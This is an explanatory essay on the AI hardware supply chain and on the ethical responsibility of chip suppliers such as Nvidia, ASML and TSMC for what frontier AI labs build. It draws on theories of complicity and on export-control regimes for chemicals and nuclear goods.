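# The ethics of building hardware for frontier AI

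## What hardware does frontier AI need, and who supplies it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the work of building them. These models depend on AI hardware, which means AI chips (processors specialised for the calculations the models require), memory, networking, servers and manufacturing equipment. A small number of companies supply most of it. The best known is Nvidia, an American chip designer. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, are less familiar to the public but at least as hard to replace.

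The ethical questions are whether companies should build this hardware at all, how responsible they are for what their customers do with it, and how anyone could weigh its benefits against its dangers. The answers may differ between companies that make memory, those that make chips for running chatbots, and those that make machines for printing circuits, so it helps to know how these products fit together.

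### Training, inference and the AI chip

A developer trains a model by starting with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model makes predictions about a vast body of data, and after each batch the training program changes the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and lasts months. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to work through a long task, is called inference. It continues as long as people use the model, and its cost rises with use.

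Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The multiplications rarely depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes much of its area to handling varied instructions quickly, one after another. An AI chip uses that area for arithmetic units that work in parallel, and it uses short number formats, often eight bits long, that need less circuitry and energy. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a guide from a careers organisation, quotes a 2020 estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. A thousandfold gain equals about 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace.

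Compute means computing power, counted either as calculations performed or as the capacity to perform them. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, measures capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' stated specifications, and real performance can differ.

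### One chip, from design to data centre

Many companies help produce a single AI chip. Nvidia, for example, designs the B300, a chip from the generation before its newest, but does not manufacture it. A few companies dominate AI chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Chips that Google and Amazon design, largely for their own data centres, provide much of the rest. AMD and China's Huawei are the other large designers.

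The design goes to a factory that builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the factory deposits a film of material, covers it with a light-sensitive coating and projects the circuit pattern onto it. It then develops the pattern, etches away the excess, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the coating. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

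Projecting the pattern is lithography, and it sets a limit on how small the circuit's features can be. The relation is

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything else that engineers can tune. ASML's newest machines raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which shrinks the smallest feature by 40% if the other terms stay the same. For the finest layers chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, because of its very short wavelength. ASML is the only company in the world that makes EUV machines.

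ASML depends on specialist suppliers such as the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf and can raise its output of lithography systems only gradually, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026).

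TSMC buys ASML's machines and fabricates the B300's processor. Epoch AI estimates that it controls about 90% of the world's fabrication at the most advanced sizes. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts its share of all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. But AI chips have so far taken up only a small part of TSMC's advanced factories. The four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and other products used the rest, so an AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them.

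AI chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. HBM has almost no other use, and three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier, so shares can change quickly. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) attributes SK Hynix's lead to its position as a key supplier to Nvidia.

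The B300 has 288 gigabytes of this memory, about twice the H200's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. All three makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

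Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections than a circuit board could. This step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, before TSMC expanded. Epoch AI's estimates of the four American designers' share of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025 range from about 80% to over 90%. Capacity was around 70,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reported that TSMC has since raised its target to 125,000.

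The finished chip then goes into a server, typically with several others. This step has more suppliers than the earlier ones, and Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro all assemble AI servers. The servers go into a data centre, which draws roughly twice as much power as the chips alone. Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Some suppliers also own part of their customers. ASML, for example, owns about 11% of the French lab Mistral.

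### Why the links between chips matter

No single chip can train a frontier model, and many models are too big to run on one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, occupies about 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least four B300s to hold it. An interconnect links many chips so that they work as one machine. Nvidia sells its own interconnects for chips within a rack and for racks across a building, and Broadcom supplies the switching chips for many rival systems.

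In training, the links between chips limit how much a developer gains by adding more of them. A common method gives each chip a different slice of the data. Each chip works out how the parameters should change, and all the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. If a step takes nine seconds of calculation and one second of exchange, using ten times as many chips on the same data cuts the calculation to 0.9 seconds. If the exchange still takes one second, the step lasts 1.9 seconds. The developer has paid for ten times the hardware, but the run is only about five times as fast and the chips are idle more than half the time. Engineers can reduce this problem by overlapping calculation with exchange and by using larger batches, but these methods only help up to a point. Beyond it, only faster links make a larger cluster worth building.

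Developers put their chips close together because distance makes it slower and harder for the chips to exchange information. 80,000 Hours says the chips for a frontier training run have to share a facility for this reason, though Google trained its 2023 Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that growth in training compute had come mainly from larger clusters. The biggest now hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

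### From compute to capability

The most familiar way to use compute to improve AI is to do larger training runs. Researchers have found that performance on many measures improves predictably as developers train with more compute and more data. These patterns are called scaling laws. Each further gain of the same size, however, takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Running at 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days to complete such a run.

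The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Developers first test many ideas at smaller scale, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once, and some of those tests will lead to better algorithms.

Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model can run and how long each can work on a problem. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running models (inference) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference earns revenue that pays for more chips. It also produces synthetic data for training later models. 80,000 Hours raises the more speculative possibility that AI systems running on the same chips could work as researchers and speed up AI research.

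AI capability also depends on algorithms and data. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, far faster than hardware has improved. A shortage of good data could slow progress even if chips were plentiful. An algorithmic advance could let developers do much more with the chips they already have. This is one way to create a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it. So the same increase in chip supply can produce different increases in capability, although the two have risen together for more than a decade.

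### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute in newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the annual rate was roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak, and a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips could explain the apparent slowdown. The supply of AI compute can grow faster than ASML's output of machines because each generation of chips does more calculations per wafer, and because AI chip designers can take wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones.

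The leading developers have expanded faster than the market. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued while the supply of new chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest training runs' share of new chips would double every year, which cannot go on for long.

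For now, only a modest share of AI chips is used to build or run the leading labs' models. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab brings the total to about 6 million.

### The kinds of venture

Companies in this business make several quite different products. A training chip has to do heavy calculation and exchange data quickly with thousands of other chips. An inference chip can work in much smaller groups, and its buyers care most about the cost and speed of each answer, which often depend more on memory than on arithmetic. Amazon named its Trainium and Inferentia chip lines after these two jobs. In practice the jobs overlap, since inference also generates training data.

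An interconnect company sells hardware that connects chips. This hardware reduces the time chips spend waiting, which makes larger training runs worthwhile. Manufacturing equipment is the least tied to any particular model. The same lithography machine can print circuits for phones, cars or AI chips, and it does so for decades. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

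Verification hardware is meant to let someone other than a chip's owner check what the chip is doing. It may be a separate device or a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature inside a chip or server that helps verify or limit its use.

Most of these products are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and serious harm. A venture's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, can be much smaller than its sales suggest. For example, a new AI chip that needs high-bandwidth memory from makers that have already sold out may partly displace other companies' chips instead of adding to the world's supply.

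## How does this business differ from ordinary hardware?

Makers of laptops, phones and cars also sell products that people can put to good or bad use, and few would hold them responsible for what every buyer does. Those who want stricter standards for AI hardware usually argue that it differs in several ways. AI chips are a scarce input to one fast-moving technology, and a few customers buy much of the supply. The feared harm is global and perhaps irreversible. The same chip can serve medicine or weapons research, the seller keeps some influence after the sale, and governments license exports. Most of these features have close parallels in other industries. But the largest supplier has also begun to finance its customers and buy stakes in them, so it is harder to treat as only a seller.

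### A scarce product with few buyers

Data centres accounted for 93% of Nvidia's reported revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026, or $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year but that supply would limit growth to about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia has responded by booking memory and factory capacity years ahead, which may leave less for rival chip designers. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October.

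Unlike a seller with plenty of stock, a supplier of scarce AI chips makes other customers wait whenever it serves one. Even a first-come, first-served rule favours somebody, so the supplier influences which labs can train large models first, whether or not it wants to. However, carmakers' suppliers faced similar choices during the 2021 chip shortage, and shortages usually end.

The product's narrow range of uses is likely to last longer. A steelmaker rarely knows whether its next tonne will end up in a bridge or a tank. Nvidia can be fairly sure its next data-centre system will train or run AI models, even if it doesn't know which ones. The same is true of makers of high-bandwidth memory, but much less so of ASML, whose machines have many other uses.

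There are also few buyers. In a quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reported that three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to July. In the last three months of that period, it listed only one large customer, at 16%, whereas a year earlier two had together provided 39%. These figures are an imperfect guide to who uses the chips, because direct customers include distributors and server assemblers.

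Sales to hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, made up $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's executives present this growth as evidence of a broad customer base. But Kress also told analysts in August that hyperscalers were renting capacity from smaller clouds to supplement their own, so hyperscalers use some of the chips that smaller clouds buy.

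Makers of jet engines and fighter aircraft also have few buyers. The fewer buyers a supplier has, the less reasonably it can claim not to know what they do with its products. A shop that sells a million laptops can't investigate every buyer, but a company that sells one customer tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment can afford to find out what the equipment is for. This reasoning is weaker further down the chain, where a small cloud provider may rent the same chips by the hour to thousands of users.

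### Harm without borders, from chips with no fixed purpose

A defective airbag can kill the people in one car, and the manufacturer can then recall the other airbags. People who worry about frontier AI fear a model that helps someone create a pandemic, or one that its developers can no longer control. Either could hurt people everywhere, and a recall would come too late.

Some ordinary products, such as fossil fuels, have done global and lasting damage. But each tonne of coal adds a little to that damage, while most AI chips would add nothing to a catastrophe and a few large clusters might be responsible for nearly all of it. A supplier could therefore find that its average sale is harmless and still have made one that contributed enormously to a catastrophe.

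The chips have no fixed purpose. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* describes LillyPod, a system with more than 1,000 Nvidia chips that the drug company Eli Lilly uses for genomics and drug discovery. AMD's chips power El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that simulates the condition of American nuclear weapons. Tuolumne, a smaller related machine, uses the same type of chip for unclassified science. The owner can change what a machine does by loading another program, and the old program leaves no mark on the silicon, so an inspector who examined the chip would learn almost nothing about its use.

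All of this is also true of ordinary computers, but AI chips differ in how much one owner can do with a large number of them.

### What the seller keeps after the sale

Unlike a steelmaker, Nvidia continues to influence and contribute to its customers' work after delivery, because they depend on CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips. When Nvidia improves CUDA, chips it sold years ago become faster and more efficient, and the company advertises this as a benefit. Nvidia also decides which customers get early deliveries of its next generation of chips.

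Phone and tractor makers have similar ties to their customers, and some can disable a machine remotely. Nvidia has less control in one respect, because its chips would keep working as before if it stopped sending a customer updates. Big customers can also seek alternatives. An analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing their own chips. The seller's leverage is mainly over the next purchase, and it shrinks as alternatives improve.

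Export licences add a legal check on sales abroad. They show that officials consider the product a security risk, but governments have also required them for machine tools and fast computers for decades. Licences do little about domestic sales. Customers with headquarters in the United States provided 62% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July, so a supplier like Nvidia could not rely on licensing to settle the ethical questions about most of its business.

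### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By August it had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its equity investments of all kinds stood at $99 billion in July, and it had promised another $25 billion.

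Nvidia also guarantees other companies' payments. The largest case is a data-centre campus that SB Energy, a company linked to the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years, but it lacks the credit rating that such a long commitment normally requires. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments, up to $105 billion. The guarantees start as each of nine phases opens, with the first expected in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028, and they end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory rating. In exchange for the guarantees, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

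Nvidia estimates its revenue from the current generation of hardware at about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, equipping the site's 4.25 gigawatts once would bring in about $170 billion, and Nvidia expects the site to be upgraded several times. By November, Nvidia's credit guarantees to all customers had reached $118 billion.

Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies by agreeing to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, which reassures the lenders. In return, it takes a share of the rental income above the guaranteed amount. Kress told analysts that under this model Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

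AMD's arrangement with OpenAI works in the opposite direction, giving the customer a stake in its supplier and a reason to want that supplier to prosper. Under a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI is to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns these shares in stages, as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. Google and Amazon combine even more roles, since they design chips, rent them to Anthropic and own part of the company.

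Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier's money returns to it as sales. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026), Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, said the support makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be without it. Kress reportedly asked colleagues in the spring how Nvidia chose the start-ups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the focus of the inquiry is unclear and the agency may find nothing wrong.

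In August Kress defended the deals. She argued that the labs have plenty of customers and lack only the computing power to serve them, and that if a lab failed, Nvidia could move the hardware to somebody else. She expected roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year to come from labs it supports financially, and the rest from customers that have strong credit or the backing of a company that does. The practice is not new. Telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost a great deal when those customers collapsed.

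Investors mostly want to know whether the demand is real, but the ethical question is whether Nvidia still deals with these labs at arm's length, as an independent party with no interest in the buyer beyond the sale. It probably does for about three-quarters of its expected business, but it's hard to see how it could with the labs it finances.

An investor profits from what the lab does with the chips, so it has to learn about the lab's plans. Kress told analysts in November that before helping to finance a customer's data centre, Nvidia looks "very deeply" at the company and what it has planned. A supplier that investigates a customer's prospects this closely can't say that the customer's activities are none of its business, and it could ask about safety in the same meetings.

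Financing also creates a conflict of interest. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" if AI spending falters, because its sales and its investments would fall together. The same would happen if a lab slowed down for safety reasons, as some AI executives urged in September 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported then that market watchers expected only a brief effect on chip shares. A lab that paused long enough to miss its rent could also trigger Nvidia's guarantee.

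Such shareholdings don't give Nvidia control over how a lab trains its models. But a supplier with scarce chips and plenty of capital can obtain more than money, as Nvidia did in the Ohio deal when it asked for exclusivity and got it. It is unknown whether Nvidia could have obtained a safety commitment on the same terms, but a supplier in that position can't plausibly claim to have no leverage.

### Three other trades

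Several industries already have rules for sellers whose products might help someone commit mass violence. These industries differ in how people recognise a harmful use and what the seller must do about it.

Ordinary chips are the product closest to frontier AI hardware. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones found chips from American manufacturers. Many were types also used in household appliances. In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined four of the manufacturers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Much of the trade ran through distributors and intermediaries in other countries, and the subcommittee faulted the companies for doing too little to check where their products went.

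Proof that hardware was put to harmful use tends to arrive after the harm, when somebody reads the markings on a piece of wreckage, so the seller has to look for warning signs before a sale. American exporters must check customers against lists of barred parties, and they break the law if they ship goods knowing that the buyer intends a prohibited use. Being aware that such a use is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to look. Official guidance lists red flags, such as a buyer whose business has no obvious need for the product. These rules are difficult to apply to a part that costs a few dollars and passes through several resellers, but they should be easier to apply to a rack of AI servers that costs millions.

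Precursor chemicals are a harder case, because the legitimate trade is large and the same substance can end up in a weapon. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by defining a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical or its precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The owner of a warehouse full of a precursor would therefore need to explain it if they made no matching product, though a few kilograms in a laboratory might not raise concern.

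The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary commercial use. Member governments pass its requirements on to companies, which must declare production above set amounts and admit international inspectors. Exporting Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, to countries outside the convention is generally illegal. To export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large volumes, to those countries, a company needs a certificate from the buyer's government that names the end user and the use and rules out resale.

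Nuclear suppliers face the strictest conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments set up after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, now has 48 members and publishes guidelines that each applies through its own law. Suppliers normally export reactors, enrichment equipment and similar items to a country without nuclear weapons only if it accepts international inspection of all its nuclear material. Its government must also promise not to use the goods for explosives and to ask permission before passing them on. Inspectors measure and count the material, and a shortfall is a sign of diversion. A separate list covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, and governments should refuse to license them where the risk of diversion is unacceptable. The company must apply for the licence and describe the buyer and the use truthfully, but the government decides whether to grant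 it.

Parts of these systems would transfer to AI hardware. The size of an order is as informative for chips as for chemicals, because ten chips can't train a frontier model and 100,000 can. The largest clusters are also about as hard to hide as a power station. But compute has no equivalent of weighing uranium, because two training runs can use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks and produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

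A deeper problem is that all these rules are designed to catch a customer who lies or whose goods go astray, such as a missile factory posing as an appliance maker or a pesticide plant that makes nerve gas at night. Some threats from AI fit this pattern, for instance a criminal group renting chips under a false name. But critics of frontier AI worry most about a lab that says it is buying chips to build the most capable model in the world, and then builds it. If the model caused a disaster, any end-use certificate the lab signed would still have been accurate. Governments agree that nerve gas is a weapon, but no treaty defines which AI models are too dangerous to build.

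Tobacco and fossil fuels also do harm when customers use them as intended, but scientists can measure that harm, and governments can tax or limit it. With frontier AI, supplier and customer may have to judge a danger nobody has yet observed, in a product that doesn't exist when the supplier ships the chips.

### The case for treating chips like electricity

Nvidia's sustainability report describes AI as "infrastructure, like electricity and the internet". If that is right, most of the special standards for chip suppliers look misguided. Every data centre needs electricity as much as it needs chips, and it also needs steel, concrete and ordinary computers. Nobody expects the power company to read a lab's research plans or the steelmaker to estimate the chance of a rogue model. If being indispensable made a supplier responsible, all of these suppliers would be responsible, and the word "responsible"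 would lose its meaning.

Suppliers have good reasons to leave such judgements to others. The lab knows far more about its model than any supplier does, and governments have the authority to set limits that apply to everyone. Societies generally want providers of basic services to treat customers equally, and many require it of utilities, because a company that can cut people off for their choices has dangerous power. Few people would want Nvidia to decide which universities may study virology. Nvidia also has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give it a financial motive to judge those labs safe and their competitors reckless.

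This argument is a sound reply to the demand that suppliers judge every use of their products. It is also a good defense of the many companies that sell cables, cooling equipment or general-purpose machines. It is less convincing for a company that sells most of its output for one purpose to buyers it knows well.

The steel industry has light duties for its general product and heavier ones for specialised versions. Anyone can buy construction steel, but maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy that suits the spinning parts of uranium centrifuges, is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. The United States likewise spent decades restricting exports of the fastest computers while leaving slower ones alone.

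The comparison with utilities can also count against Nvidia. A utility that must serve everyone typically has a regulator overseeing its prices and terms, whereas Nvidia chooses its customers, negotiates exclusive sites and takes shares in some of the companies it supplies. Kress said on the August call that Nvidia is "a neutral partner" to governments and smaller clouds because it owns no cloud itself. But a company that picks the labs it expects to win can't then defend itself by claiming to be neutral.

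Under a reasonable standard, a supplier that sells a general product to many buyers would therefore have few obligations. Those obligations would increase as the product gets more specialised, the orders get larger and the supplier's stake in the buyer grows. The table compares AI hardware with ordinary hardware on each feature.

| Feature of AI hardware | Closest parallel | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|
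| Scarce input to one technology | Car chips in the 2021 shortage | Degree |
| A few buyers take much of the output | Jet engines, fighter aircraft | Degree |
| Possible harm is global and irreversible | Nuclear exports | Kind, if the danger is real |
| Same product serves medicine and weapons research | Ordinary computers, precursor chemicals | Degree |
| Seller keeps influence through software and allocation | Phones, tractors | Degree |
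| Governments license exports | Machine tools, fast computers | Degree |
| Supplier finances or part-owns its customers | Telecoms equipment in the late 1990s | Degree, but very large |
| Feared harm can come from the use the buyer declared | Fossil fuels, tobacco | Kind |

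## Is a supplier responsible for what its customers build?

Complicity means moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery, but the dealer who sold the driver the car usually isn't. A chip supplier that knows its customers well, and finances some of them, falls somewhere in between. Philosophers, the United Nations and the courts disagree about whether a supplier has to share its customer's aims to be responsible, but nearly all of them give great weight to what the supplier knew.

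### Two accounts of complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. On the common view that a person answers only for the difference his or her own act makes, every airman could truthfully say that he had done almost nothing, and nobody would be responsible for destroying the city.

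Kutz rejects this conclusion and argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's action is accountable for all the harm it causes, however little difference they made. Taking part means intending to do one's share of a joint project, so a navigator who plotted the course for the raid took part in it despite hating it.

Under this rule, participants can't escape responsibility by pointing out that somebody else would have done the job. But the rule applies only to people who have joined the project. A petrol station attendant who sells fuel to an arsonist intends only to sell fuel, even if he suspects what it is for. Kutz treats such facilitation as a problem case, because the seller may know the buyer's aim without adopting it. By this test, Nvidia is only a seller to most of its customers. Its position with OpenAI is less clear, because it owns part of the lab and has guaranteed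 some of the lab's future rent.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should know, both that they are contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. One of their main examples is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and diverted food to their militias. The aid agencies did not want this, but they knew about it and kept delivering food, which was enough to make them complicit by Lepora and Goodin's standard.

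Lepora and Goodin treat blame as a matter of degree and set out roughly how its parts combine:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper's blame for someone else's wrong depends on the helper's responsibility, how bad the wrong is and how much the helper contributed. Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acted and how much they knew, so someone who had no choice, or couldn't have known, bears no blame. Contribution depends on several things, including how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong itself and whether the helper could undo it. Nobody can put real numbers on these factors, but a small contribution to an enormous wrong can be as bad as a large contribution to a modest one. Someone who wants the wrong to succeed deserves blame even if the help was trivial.

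At a minimum, a contribution counts toward complicity only if the wrong could realistically happen in some way that depends on it. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes justified. An agency that stays in the camps is complicit in what the militias do with its food, but it may still be right to stay, because the refugees would otherwise starve. By the same reasoning, proof that a chipmaker is complicit would not settle whether it should stop selling.

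### The factors applied to chips

Badness is the hardest factor to judge here, because people disagree about whether anyone is doing wrong. A government that uses chips to track a persecuted minority plainly is, but training a frontier model is generally legal, and many people think it does good. Critics answer that the labs are risking other people's lives without their consent. On this view, taking the risk is wrong even if it turns out well, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or well worth taking, will see no wrong for a supplier to be complicit in. Suppliers therefore can't use a theory of complicity to decide whether frontier AI is too dangerous, only to work out what follows for them if it is.

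Nvidia knows that its chips contribute to frontier AI, and it looks closely at the plans of the labs it helps to finance. It is less clear whether it knows that the labs are doing wrong, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks that current fears are exaggerated. But a sincere belief excuses a supplier only if it is reasonable, and a company that would lose a large part of its sales by changing its mind has good reason to check its opinion with people who have no stake in the answer. Companies further up the supply chain, such as SK Hynix and ASML, know less about who will use their products.

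Suppliers also differ in how essential they are. No chipmaker can produce today's leading AI chips without ASML's EUV machines. Many labs would struggle without Nvidia, but Google has its own chips. A cable maker is easy to replace. The most essential supplier can also be the most remote, since an ASML machine may run for decades and make chips for buyers ASML never meets. A firm that assembles a cluster for one named lab works close to the project but has many competitors. Lepora and Goodin consider both closeness and necessity when assigning blame, so each of these companies would bear some blame if the project were wrong. Nvidia would bear more, because it is close to the labs and hard to replace.

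Neither suppliers nor labs want a catastrophe, so they share no wrongful purpose if the wrong is the catastrophe itself. If the wrong is taking the risk, a supplier that owns part of a lab looks worse, because it can profit when the lab trains a larger model and so has its own reason to want the training to go ahead. It could answer this charge by making safety a condition of its investment. An investor that never raises safety comes close to adopting the lab's project as its own, which is the condition in Kutz's stricter test.

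### What the UN asks of companies

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. They aren't binding, but many large companies have accepted them, and some governments have used them as a model for legislation. Under the principles, companies should look for harm they are doing or might do to human rights, and their duties depend on how they are connected to that harm.

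| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A chipmaker uses forced labour in its own factory | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A chipmaker adapts a system so that police can track a minority | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help provide a remedy |
| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A customer commits abuses with standard servers, without the maker's encouragement | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

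Leverage here means the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A company that lacks it should try to gain some, for instance by acting with other companies. Before ending the relationship, it should consider how severe the harm is, how much it depends on the relationship and whether leaving would hurt people. The more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see improvement.

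A company can move from one row of the table to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank might start out linked to a client's abuses and later contribute to them, if it learned of the problem and took no reasonable steps to address it. If the same reasoning holds for chips, a supplier that sells standard servers through a distributor is at most linked to what the eventual user does. A supplier that finances a lab's data centre, and then hears that the lab can't control its systems, is much closer to contributing.

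The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights fit frontier AI imperfectly. John Ruggie, who drafted them, was mainly concerned with abuses such as forced labour, which have identifiable victims, whereas a lab that takes a reckless risk may never harm anyone. But the principles also cover potential harm. Under them, companies should prioritise the most severe harms and those that would be irreversible, and critics describe an AI catastrophe as both.

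Nvidia has endorsed the principles. Its *Human Rights Policy* (2022) describes its chips as programmable and general-purpose. The company checks customers against US government restrictions, hires outside researchers when it knows too little about a buyer, and promises not to pursue business it believes to be "illegal, unethical, or immoral". It also admits that it can't vet every future use of its chips or monitor them in the field.

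The policy's strongest promise, in its 2022 wording, was about human rights abuses. If Nvidia became aware of a concern that a business partner was using its products in connection with such abuses, it would restrict or stop business until it had "high confidence" that this wasn't happening. The promise didn't depend on proof, and in one respect it went further than the UN principles, which allow a company to try persuasion first. Nvidia promised less about dangers that fall short of abuse. It reserved the right to decline business that might create an "unacceptable risk of harm" but did not commit to using that right, so it could choose whether to act against a reckless lab.

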